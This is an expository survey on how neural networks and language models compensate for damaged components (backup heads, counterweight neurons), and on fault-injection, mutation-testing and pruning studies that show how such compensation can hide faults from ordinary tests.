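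To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP layer in Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that layer compensated most, they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Usually this neuron had been lowering the correct token's score and now lowered it less, even though the layer as a whole almost always raised that score. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, they found that on more than 40% of the tokens where a removed head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

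Different neurons do the erasing on different texts. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens, so an engineer could not identify the erasing neurons once and monitor only those. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons shift by small amounts that mostly cancel out.

### Turning a signal down by degrees

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with the component working and with it removed, so it can't show whether the rest of the network responds gradually or suddenly. Ahmad and colleagues therefore measured the response at several points on their dose scale, which runs from $\lambda = +1$ (the normal value) through $0$ (no information about the answer) to $-1$ (the value on the opposite statement) and beyond.

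The researchers studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for between 53% and 57% of the right verdict's lead over the wrong one. Using only the weights, they chose other units to watch. These were neurons, or similar directions in the output of a layer or head, that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". They fixed the list before changing the core.

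To measure a unit's contribution $E$, they held the core at a dose $\lambda$ and replaced the unit's value with the one it has on the opposite statement, with the core there at the matching dose. $E$ is the resulting fall in the margin of the right verdict, so it is positive if the unit supports that verdict and negative if it opposes it. Over the natural range of the core's values, the contributions roughly follow a straight line:

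$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The term "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope $\gamma$ measures how much of the core's signal passes through the unit and in which direction. Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

One neuron in Mistral's last layer has an own value of about $-0.39$ and a slope of about $-0.40$. The neuron lowers the margin by 0.79 when the core's signal is at its normal value and by 0.39 when the signal is gone. When the signal is reversed, the neuron has almost no effect on the margin.

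Of the 81 units that the core can influence, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio does not reliably show how common each type is in the whole network, because the researchers chose the units for the words those units write.

The researchers fitted the lines at doses of $+1$, $0$ and $-1$, then tested them at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The typical prediction missed by 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is a fairly weak test of the formula because the new doses lie between the old ones. Joining the neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the new results better than the fitted line did, so the response has some curvature. It also flattens beyond full reversal. Each measurement is an average over roughly 500 pairs of statements,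 so it could look smooth even if the response to each statement jumped at a different dose.

The weights partly predict the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the direction each unit reads. The better the two aligned, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. In principle, someone could use this alignment to list likely responders before anything breaks. But it does not predict whether a unit will be a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates with a unit's effect in the intact model about as strongly as with the slope.

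Reversing the core's signal also shows a use for counterweights that deleting it doesn't. One neuron in Gemma normally lowers the margin on true statements by 1.42. When the researchers reversed the signal, the neuron raised the margin by 0.47, nearly a third of the lead that the right verdict still had. The neuron subtracts part of what the core writes, so if the core writes something wrong, it subtracts part of the error. In the earlier example with P and N, an error of 1 in P would reach the output as 0.3. Counterweights may therefore partly protect against a part that produces wrong values, though they can't replace one that produces nothing. They would probably do less against a value a thousand times too large, because the response flattens.

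### How much of this is rescaling?

The final division can amplify a component's contribution after a removal, but this isn't the whole explanation for the changes Ahmad and colleagues observed. If the division multiplies every contribution by $g = S/S'$, it can't turn an opposing unit into a supporting one, because $g$ is always positive. Yet many of the counterweights changed sign when the core was pushed far enough.

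Rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in any of the three neurons examined, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. That maximum comes from Qwen's strongest counterweight, which went from $-2.86$ to $+4.08$ on true statements at the most extreme dose, a change of 6.94. The factor $g$ was 0.89, so rescaling accounts for $(0.89 - 1) \times (-2.86) \approx 0.31$ of that change. When the dose took the core no further than full reversal, the largest share was 0.6%.

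*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested the backup heads in GPT-2 small more directly. The researchers recorded the divisor at every normalization step in the intact model and reused these values after removing the name movers, which made rescaling impossible. The effect of ablating a backup still grew, by 81% as much as when rescaling was possible. The average growth for all other heads fell from about zero to below zero, so the backups stood out more. The score for recovering them rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

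| Study | What the researchers changed | What they took a share of | Share due to rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | One head, given its output on unrelated text | The removed head's direct effect | About 30% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | The core neurons, moved towards and past their opposite values | The change in a counterweight's contribution | At most 4.5% |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Three name movers, set to zero | The growth in the backups' ablation effects | About 19% |

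These figures are shares of different things, so they don't contradict one another. The 30% is the share of a lost contribution to the output that rescaling restores. The other two figures measure how much of a change rescaling explains in components that researchers had already singled out. The *Conditional Co-Ablation* score is also in squared units, so if the backups' effects in the intact model are small, a 19% drop in the score means a drop of only about 10% in the size of the effect.

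The type of disturbance also matters. Deleting a component usually shrinks the stream. Reversing a signal replaces it with an opposite one of similar size, so the stream need not shrink, and on Qwen's true statements it grew. Ahmad and colleagues say that their low ceiling does not apply to deletions. The most reasonable reading is that rescaling accounts for a real part of the repair after a deletion but is not the main reason the backups or counterweights respond.

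### Recruited backups or released opposition

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes backups as dormant until the removal of the primaries activates them. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing is activated, and that a deletion merely releases an opposition that was there all along. The measurements behind the two accounts are closer than the descriptions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also turned the three name movers down in steps:

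| Share of the name movers' output removed | Margin of the right name | Size of the backups' output (intact = 1) | Average loss of margin from removing one backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.04 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.08 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.11 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.15 | 0.104 |

The backup heads already help a little in the intact model, and their importance grows in almost equal steps, with no sign of a sudden switch, so "dormant" is too strong. "Released opposition" doesn't describe them well either, because on average they support the right name from the start and matter about twice as much at the end.

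A component that always cancels part of the primary's signal and one that replaces part of it after removal can both produce a straight line with a negative slope. Let $x$ be the primary's signal, which is 1 normally and 0 after removal. Suppose one component adds $-0.7x$ and another adds $0.7(1 - x)$. As the signal disappears, the first rises gradually from $-0.7$ to 0 and the second from 0 to 0.7, so both have a slope of $-0.7$ and score 0.7 for self-repair. But the total falls from 0.3 to 0 with the first component and from 1 to 0.7 with the second, so most of the answer survives only with the second.

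The difference lies in what the component contributes once the signal is gone, which is the "own" term in their formula. In each of the four models, the strongest counterweight has a negative own value, so it still opposes the right verdict when the core's signal is gone, but less than before. About a third of the 52 counterweights have positive own values, but most of these are tiny, and only three, all in Mistral, exceed 0.02. One of the three raises the margin by 0.22 when the core works normally and by 0.30 when the core's signal is gone, so it behaves like a weak backup. On this task, most of the compensation in the chosen units therefore seems to be released opposition.

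Compensation looks more mixed in the name task. The documented backups supplied about half of the replacement, and weaker opposition among other heads accounted for much of the rest. When Ahmad and colleagues applied their doses to this task, two of the documented backups, heads 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded.

This doesn't contradict the growth in the table above, which is an average over all eight backups. The choice of intervention may also have played a part. *Conditional Co-Ablation* silenced three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues changed only two, and moved them towards copying the other name, so at every dose these heads still wrote some mixture of names into the stream. A backup that responds when no name has been copied would therefore have changed little. This explanation would fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that backup heads respond to something other than the predicted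 name, but none of these studies tested it. If it is right, the dose method works well for finding counterweights but could miss some backups.

Ahmad and colleagues are right that the capacity to compensate is present before any damage, but this is true of every mechanism here. An ablation does not change the weights of later components, so their response must already follow from those weights. How well a fault is hidden depends on how much of the right answer remains after these components respond.

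### Why training would produce compensation

McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation looks like a waste of parameters, since a model in normal use never loses a layer. Dropout can't fully explain it, because Chinchilla compensates despite being trained without dropout, but dropout may strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression was weaker in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2, which was trained with it. These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate dropout's effect. Training the same model with and without dropout would be a better test.

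McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may act as a kind of natural dropout. If a weight update occasionally breaks a component, a network whose other parts can cover for it will lose less accuracy, and training may favour such arrangements. They stress that this is conjecture. One could look for evidence by checking saved copies of a model from successive stages of training to see whether components break and whether compensation increases afterwards.

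Counterweights may exist for reasons unrelated to damage. A language model's training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Raising the model's confidence in a token from 99% to 99.9% reduces the penalty by only 0.009 if the token is right. If the token is wrong, the correct token's probability can be at most 0.1% instead of 1%, which adds about 2.3 to the lowest possible penalty. A component that lowers very high confidence can therefore be useful, even if it usually makes the right answer less likely. Head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence more than any other head, although McDougall and colleagues caution that this could be a side effect.

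They offer two other theories. Early heads may copy words too readily, so later heads learn to correct them, or the cause may be that GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to read words and to predict them, which pushes it towards repeating the current word. The second can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models use separate tables and still show some copy suppression. If any of these theories is right, much of the compensation after an ablation is a by-product of ordinary error correction.

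The counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' study appear before a model is trained to follow instructions, since the same neurons responded in the pretrained versions of all four models. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, they restored 11% to 27% of the lost margin in the pretrained versions and 6% to 11% in the instruction-trained versions. Their absolute effect was often larger after instruction training, but the lost margin had grown even more.

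Rushing and Nanda favour a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers reduce whatever error remains in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. The component that adds $0.7(1 - x)$ does this. If an earlier head has already corrected most of the error, later heads have little left to correct, but if it hasn't, one of them makes the correction instead.

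There is some evidence that a head's output also marks the job as done. Some heads contributed less when their own output was added to their input, and for one head in GPT-2 medium the reduction grew with the amount added. In another test, the backup name movers began to copy names when given the input that the name movers normally receive.

Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. Some heads contribute more when they receive their own output. In informal checks, induction and previous-token heads seemed to have no backups. Some tasks also need several steps in a fixed order, which a single later head can't easily repeat. Rushing and Nanda therefore think the hypothesis applies to only some jobs.

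Where a signal from an earlier head keeps backup heads inactive, the kind of fault matters a great deal. Removing the earlier head also removes the signal that its job is done, so the backups can take over its job. A damaged head might still write that signal while copying the wrong name or no name at all. The backups would then stay largely inactive, and an experiment that only deletes heads would overestimate how well the network compensates for damage.

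## Tests that plant faults in a network and count how many stay invisible

Deleting a head shows how a network compensates for a missing part, but in real damage the part often remains and works incorrectly. Researchers study this kind of damage by planting faults, a method called fault injection. They flip a bit in a stored weight, hold a neuron at a fixed value or alter a line of code, and count how often the output changes. The method comes from hardware and software testing, as does a useful explanation of why a planted fault may have no visible effect.

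### Three conditions for seeing a fault

In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* (around 1992), Voas and Miller describe three things that must happen in order before a bug causes a wrong output. An input must make the computer execute the faulty code. The code must then infect the program's internal state by producing a wrong value. Finally, the wrong value must propagate to the output. If later code removes the error, they call it cancelled.

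*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A program should compute the remainder when $x + 2$ is divided by 4, but the programmer has written $3x$ instead of $x + 2$. If $x$ is 4, the faulty program computes 12 instead of 6, and a test catches the bug because the remainders are 0 and 2. A test with $x = 5$ misses it, since the values are 15 and 7, which both leave a remainder of 3.

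Masking breaks the last of the three links. In the Colosseum example, the model runs the damaged part A on every prompt, and A writes a wrong number every time, but B keeps the answer right. The remainder example is less serious than a full OR gate, where no input reveals the bug, because a tester who tries enough values of $x$ will find one that does.

*PIE* (Voas, 1992) turns the three conditions into probabilities that a tester can estimate by running the program. The tester estimates the first by counting how often random inputs reach a given line, and the second by altering that line and counting how often the internal values change. The tester estimates the third by overwriting a variable mid-run and counting how often the output changes, which is close to ablating a component.

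Suppose half of all inputs reach a line, a fault there produces a wrong value 34.5% of the time, and 30% of wrong values reach the output. Multiplying these rates gives a random test about a 5% chance of exposing the fault, so 57 tests would have a 95% chance of finding it. If only one wrong value in 1,000 reaches the output, it takes more than 17,000 tests to have the same chance, and if none does, these tests cannot expose the fault.

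Voas and Miller also found a rough way to predict where errors disappear. Code that turns many possible inputs into few possible outputs tends to hide faults, so they recommend that such code report more of its internal state. A language model makes a similar reduction when it chooses one token from tens of thousands of logits.

Jahangirova and colleagues list earlier studies in which between 7.4% and 78% of errors in ordinary programs disappeared. Their own study used real bugs from six Java projects. When they checked the result of the single method that contained the bug, essentially no errors had disappeared (386 bugs). When they ran a whole program and checked only its final output, 11.4% had (132 bugs), which makes sense because more code runs after the error. However, all these bugs came from a database of bugs that developers had already found and fixed. A bug that never affects any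 output would probably not be in it, so the study can't show how common such bugs are.

### When a neuron absorbs an error

Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, worked out when a network cancels an error without any help from a backup. Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs to get a total $s$, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve that runs from $-1$ to $1$:

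$$f(s) = \frac{1 - e^{-s}}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

If an earlier neuron's output is wrong by $\varepsilon$ and the connection has weight $w$, this neuron's output changes by

$$e = f(s + w\varepsilon) - f(s).$$

A neuron is saturated when its total is far from zero, where the curve is almost flat. An error that lowers the total by 2 reduces a neuron's output by only 0.004 if the total was 8, but by 0.76 if it was 0.

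To turn this into a condition, Piuri sets a tolerance $\mu$, the largest acceptable gap between the neuron's output and its full value of 1. The neuron masks the error as long as

$$s + w\varepsilon \;\geq\; \ln\frac{2-\mu}{\mu},$$

with a matching condition on the negative side. For a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about 5.3. A neuron with a total of 8 therefore masks an error of $-2$ but not one of $-3$.

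The first error barely changes the output, but it removes most of the neuron's safety margin. A total of 8 could fall by 2.7 before crossing the limit, while a total of 6 can fall by only 0.7. A second error of $-2$, which would have been harmless alone, now takes the total to 4 and the output to 0.96, outside the tolerance. The first error is masked without any other component reacting, so this is a simpler form of masking than the ones in the attention heads.

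Designers can train a network so that its neurons are mostly saturated. According to Piuri, this takes longer, needs more precise weights, and can't guarantee that every error stays within the limit. The method also works less well for current language models, because most of their neurons use activation functions that are flat on only one side.

Piuri then simulated faults in small networks that sorted patterns into six classes. The networks ranged from the smallest that could do the task to about twice that size. Errors in one or a few connections hardly mattered. Errors in a whole neuron often caused many wrong classifications, even in networks with more neurons than the task required. These errors did the most harm in the output layer, where no later layer can compensate for them. Piuri concludes that neural networks are not fault tolerant by nature, although they mask some kinds of error.

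### Retraining around a defect

A network might also learn to compensate if training continues with the fault in place. Piuri first considers a simple version of this. Someone disconnects the faulty neuron $j$ and adjusts the remaining weights until every neuron in the next layer receives the same total as before. For a neuron $k$ in the next layer and an input class $p$, this requires

$$\sum_{h \neq j} \Delta w_{kh}\, x_h^{(p)} = w_{kj}\, x_j^{(p)}.$$

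The right side is what the faulty neuron used to contribute. The left side is what the healthy neurons, with outputs $x_h$, add when their weights change by $\Delta w_{kh}$.

Suppose two healthy neurons remain. On the first class they output 1 and 0, and the lost contribution was 0.6. On the second they output 0 and 1, and the lost contribution was 0.2. Raising their weights by 0.6 and 0.2 replaces both losses exactly. On a third class, both neurons output 1 and the lost contribution was 0.3, so the new weights add 0.8 instead of 0.3. No choice of weights fits all three classes. An exact repair must satisfy one equation per class, with only one unknown per healthy neuron, so a network that handles many more kinds of input than it has neurons in a layer can usually make only an approximate repair at this point in the network. Later layers may still compensate for the remaining error.

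The simulations agreed with this. Retraining removed almost all the effect of a faulty connection. When a neuron was faulty, retraining reduced wrong classifications but did not eliminate them, and more remained if the original training had stopped early.

A network can therefore learn to work around a defect that remains in place. The test score mostly recovers, and no one can tell from the score that a neuron is broken or that others are compensating for it. This can happen without anyone knowing about the defect, because retraining adjusts whatever weights reduce the error.

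Fixing the original defect could then do harm. Suppose a faulty chip silenced the neuron in the example without changing its weights, and the network learned to make up for the missing contribution of 0.6. If an engineer then replaced the chip, the neuron would contribute its 0.6 again while the network was still compensating, and the next layer would receive 0.6 too much.

### One flipped bit

Studies of hardware faults usually flip single bits. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) tested three standard image classifiers, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, by flipping one random bit per image and checking whether the predicted class changed. The class changed for 1.8% to 2.4% of images when the bit was in a weight, and for 1.3% to 1.6% when it was in an intermediate value. A small share of the other runs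 stopped with an invalid number, and between 97% and 99% of all flips left the class unchanged.

Most of these flips caused errors too small to need masking, and the networks tolerated only a minority of the huge errors. The networks store each number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the size) and 23 for the digits. Trained weights are mostly close to zero, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$. Flips in this bit caused more than 99% of the wrong classes that came from flips in weights. A random flip has a 1 in 32 (3.1%) chance of hitting it. In ResNet-50, 1.8% of all flips changed the class, so nearly 60% of the flips in this bit did. In VGG-16 the share was over 75%.

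Language models show a similar pattern. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) planted single flips in three models with four to nine billion parameters and tested them on 13 tasks. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini normally scored 85.2%. Flips made while the model produced the first token of its answer lowered this to 81.8% when they hit intermediate values and to 84.3% when they hit weights. Averaged over the three models, the largest drops were about four percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and five on tasks that required longer answers. These figures understate how often the output changed, because accuracy stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another.

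Flips in the top exponent bit again caused most of the harm, cutting Phi's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84% to 63%. Flips in any other bit left its accuracy above 80%.

The layer where the flip occurred also mattered. Flips in the first 29 of Phi's 32 layers left its ARC score between 81.3% and 82.2%, compared with about 80.3% for flips in the last three. Huang and colleagues call this self-correction and point out that few later computations can correct errors in the last layers. But the difference is only one or two points, and accuracy alone can't show whether later layers replaced the damaged information or the error was small compared with the rest of the residual stream.

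Huang and colleagues also compared the parts of a single layer. An MLP first expands its input into a longer list of numbers and then shrinks it. Flips did the least harm in the output of the expanding step and the most in the output of the shrinking step. They conclude that expanding dilutes errors and shrinking concentrates them. Voas and Miller's rule suggests another explanation. An error planted after the expanding step still has to pass through the shrinking step, which may cancel it, whereas one planted after the shrinking step goes straight into the residual stream.

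Some flips stay invisible because the model doesn't use the damaged weight during the test. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. In a Phi model of this type, flips in weights lowered the score on ARC by 0.7 points, about half the loss in the ordinary Phi model. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to only 20% to 30% of the experts being active on these questions. A fault in an inactive expert fails the first of the three conditions, not the third. No other component is compensating for it, and a question on another subject may activate that expert.

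Averages can also hide rare collapses. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes trials that randomly flipped about three of every 10,000 weight bits in OPT-125M, a small language model. Occasionally the model collapsed. When the researchers replayed the flips from those trials one at a time, they found single bits that were enough to cause the collapse, despite the model's many other parameters.

A simple check can catch the worst flips because they produce very large values. Geissler and colleagues recorded the normal range of values at many points in their networks and flagged anything outside it. For faults in weights, this caught about 99% or more of the flips that changed the class. Setting the flagged values to zero also repaired most of the damage. With ten flips at once, the share of wrong classes fell from at least half to around 1%. The method combines masking with detection, as Avižienis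 and colleagues recommend, but it works only for errors that leave the normal range, so it would miss a damaged head that copies the wrong name, because that head's values are normal.

Comparing a network with an undamaged copy can reveal smaller errors. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) describes a tool that locates damage by comparing the outputs and internal values of a suspect model with those of a clean one. Comparing internal values could reveal an error that never reaches the output. If the defect arose during training, however, there may be no clean copy.

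### Errors that enter during training

A network can absorb an error when it occurs in training and still be harmed by it later. *TrainSDC* tested this on two language models with 124 and 135 million parameters. In 1% of the training steps, the researchers flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in the output of one part of one layer. They compared the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) with that of a clean run, and recorded the largest gap and the gap at the end. Even clean runs differ slightly from each other, so they divided each gap by the largest difference they saw between clean runs.

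Faults in the MLP layers and in the information that attention heads copy caused the largest jumps in the loss, but the jumps shrank as training went on. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers a head uses to calculate how much attention to pay to each token, caused only modest jumps but left the largest gap at the end of training.

An attention head turns its scores into weights that add up to 1, so even a wildly wrong score can only make the head draw information from the wrong positions. Its output stays at a normal size, and checks on the loss or on the size of values may miss the error. The faults that were hardest to detect at the time did the most lasting damage, because training then adjusted the network's parameters as though the head had used the right positions.

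In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) planted faults at a lower level, in the graphics processor instructions that multiply matrices. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults looked like harmless numerical noise. Others caused a brief spike in the loss, and some made the weights drift permanently away from those of a clean run. They limited the damage by repeating the latest training step whenever a detector flagged a suspicious update.

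*TrainSDC* proposes calculating queries and keys twice and comparing the results. Together with the paper's other protections, this adds 1.7% to 6.8% to the running time. The comparison relies on faults being temporary and not affecting both calculations in the same way. It doesn't detect a wrong weight, because both calculations give the same wrong result.

### Altered copies of a network

Mutation testing uses planted faults to judge the tests rather than the program. A tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the same tests on all of them. A copy, called a mutant, is exposed if it fails a test that the original passes. Otherwise it survives. The test set's score is the share of mutants it exposes.

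A tester can plant a fault by changing the trained weights directly, for instance by deleting a neuron or adding noise to a layer, or by changing the training data or code and training again. Changing the data or code imitates developers' mistakes better, but it requires a baseline, because two networks trained on identical data also disagree on some inputs. A mutant, meaning a network with a planted fault, should count as exposed only if it differs from the original by more than clean runs differ from each other. *TrainSDC* judged its faults this way.

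How many mutants survive depends heavily on how the tester makes them. The results of Geissler and colleagues show this if we treat each damaged weight as a mutant. A single image exposes more than half the mutants made by flipping the top exponent bit, but almost all those made by flipping one of the 23 digit bits survive, since no such flip changed a class in these experiments. A survival rate therefore means little unless the mutations resemble the faults the tester is worried about. Even in ordinary software, mutants don't behave exactly like real bugs. When Jahangirova and colleagues checked single Java methods, 3.7% of the errors from mutants disappeared before the researchers could see them, compared with none of the errors from real bugs.

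A mutant may survive because the change doesn't affect the network's behavior, because the test set lacks the input that would expose it, or because another component compensates for it. Testers normally respond to survivors by writing more tests. That helps when an input is missing, but not when another component fully compensates for the change, so a low score may reflect the network's redundancy more than the quality of the tests. Testers can distinguish a compensated mutant from a harmless one by removing a second component.

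### Counting active neurons and ranking suspects

Software testers also measure how much of a program their tests have executed. The equivalent for networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeded some threshold on at least one test input. A low figure is useful because it means the tests never used parts of the network, which could include a backup that stays inactive until the component it backs up fails.

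High coverage is much less informative, because it measures only the first of the three conditions. In the Colosseum example, one prompt activates both A and B and brings coverage to 100%. If A then breaks and writes a large wrong number, it still counts as active, and coverage stays at 100%.

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) notes that the standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires a stricter form of coverage called MC/DC. Testers must show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the result by itself. To test A in the decision "A or B", they need a case in which B is false, so that A alone determines the result and a broken A would fail. Researchers have proposed similar criteria for neural networks, but a network may have no input that switches off part B and still requires part A. The tester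 then has to switch B off directly, which is called ablation.

Fault localization starts from failures and looks for the parts responsible. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, adapted three formulas from software debugging to rank neurons by how suspicious they are. One of them, Tarantula, is

$$\text{suspicion} = \frac{F}{F + S},$$

where $F$ is the share of failed tests on which the neuron was active and $S$ is the share of passed tests on which it was active. A neuron that was active on 8 of 10 failures and 30 of 90 successes scores $0.8/(0.8 + 0.33) \approx 0.71$. A neuron that was equally active on both scores 0.5. Eniser and colleagues then alter correctly classified images so as to increase the activity of the most suspicious neurons, and many of the new images fool the network.

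The method is meant to find neurons that training has left poorly adjusted, and it may do that well, but it is less suited to hidden faults. If another component fully compensates for a fault, the fault causes no failures from which to calculate $F$. Even when failures occur, a high score shows only that a neuron tends to be active when the network is wrong, which would also be true of a healthy neuron that responds to difficult images. A neuron that damage has silenced completely is active on no tests, so it gets either the lowest possible score or no score, depending on the formula.

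### From single faults to pairs

Almost all of these tests plant one fault at a time. In *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) warn against adding up the effects of single faults. They say that a network may perform adequately up to some number of faults and then suddenly get much worse.

The few results with several flipped bits show little sign that the faults interact. Geissler and colleagues flipped ten sign and exponent bits of weights at once, and the network misclassified at least half the images. Their single-flip results imply that one such flip changes the class about 6% to 9% of the time. If ten flips acted independently, they would change the class in roughly 48% to 59% of cases, which is close to the observed result.

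Huang and colleagues compared flipping one bit in a weight with flipping two bits in the same weight. Phi's accuracy, averaged over the 13 tasks, was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two, so two flips reduced accuracy slightly more than twice as much as one. Because both flips were in the same weight, the comparison shows how badly two flips can distort one number, but not whether two parts of the network compensate for each other's faults. The researchers left flips in different weights to future work.

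Tests that plant random pairs of faults can also miss compensation between components. Consider a network of 1,000 components arranged in 500 pairs, in which each component can fully compensate for a fault in its partner. Every test with a single fault passes. Only 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs of faults cause a failure, so a random test with two faults also passes 99.9% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 such tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But if random faults accumulate in this network without repair, the chance that both members of some pair have failed first exceeds 50% at the 38th fault.

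## Before-and-after studies of networks that were pruned, compressed or retrained

Developers often prune a finished network, deleting weights, attention heads or whole layers to make it smaller and faster. They try to delete the parts that contribute least to a test score. A backup that does nothing while its primary works is an obvious candidate, because deleting it leaves the score unchanged. The pruned network passes the same tests as before but has lost its protection against a fault in the primary.

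### Heads that looked dispensable

An early result suggested that most attention heads were unnecessary. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) studied a transformer that translates English into French. Its encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, has 96 heads in six layers. The researchers set one head at a time to zero and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures their overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points.

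They then removed more and more heads, starting with those a gradient score ranked least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, an early language model from Google, about 40%. Beyond that, both got sharply worse. Most layers also worked with a single head. But in the last layer where the decoder (the half that writes the French) attends to the English, keeping only one head lowered the score by 13.56 points.

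Such a drop could come from lost backups or just from small losses adding up, and the figures for the encoder's first layer allow a rough check. The changes from removing its 16 heads one at a time add up to a net loss of 0.40 points, and any fifteen of these changes add up to a loss of at most 0.51. Removing fifteen heads together caused a loss of 1.31 points, even with the best choice of head to keep. These heads therefore seem to matter more once the others are gone, although most of the changes from removing one head are too small to distinguish from noise.

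Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in order of how much the model's performance fell when each was removed alone. The gradient score was a better guide to which heads a model could lose together, even though removing a head alone is the most direct test of its importance.

### Examples that pruned classifiers lose

A pruned network can keep its average score and still get worse at particular things. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning, deleting the smallest weights gradually during training. They called a test image a pruning identified exemplar if the pruned networks' most common label for it differed from the unpruned networks' most common label. They used 30 networks per group because any two networks disagree on some images, even if neither is pruned.

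They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did. These are the results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Change to the network | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images whose usual label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
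| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The test for classes had a 5% threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass it by chance. The 58 classes for 16-bit storage are close to that number, and most of the 2,019 images in that row are probably borderline cases on which any two groups of networks might differ. The figures for 90% pruning are well above what chance would produce.

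The affected images were hard even for the unpruned networks, which got only about 40% of them right. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The participants also judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so not every changed answer was a real loss.

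In a second study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) looked at rare groups. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, using training images of which only 0.85% showed blond men. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The share of non-blond men wrongly labelled blond rose by half, from 0.93% to about 1.4%, while the same error for women rose by only 6%. But the share of blond people whom the networks missed rose more for women (from 19% to 27%) than for men (from 63% to 68%), so the rare group did not lose most on every measure.

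*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without added bias if developers use a different pruning method and some extra training. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) considers simpler causes for uneven losses, including how rare or complex a class is and the pruned network's reduced capacity.

None of these explanations involves a backup. A rare kind of image may depend on weights that few other images use, and the average hides the loss because the test contains few such images. A test with enough of them would have shown that those weights mattered. When a backup compensates for a defect, adding more images of the same kind would not reveal it.

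### Language models with steady averages

The same pattern appears in language models after quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that many answers flip from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changes. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), between 5% and 13.6% of answers in that study flipped, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. The 2026 paper also describes a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while average bias scores hardly changed. Responses the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch, so in many of these cases the model probably had only a slight preference for its original response.

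Pruning can also stop an answer from ranking first without removing it from the model. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it in several languages. When the model had to write its own answers, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Among the questions that the original model had answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 39% in Swahili and 12% in English.

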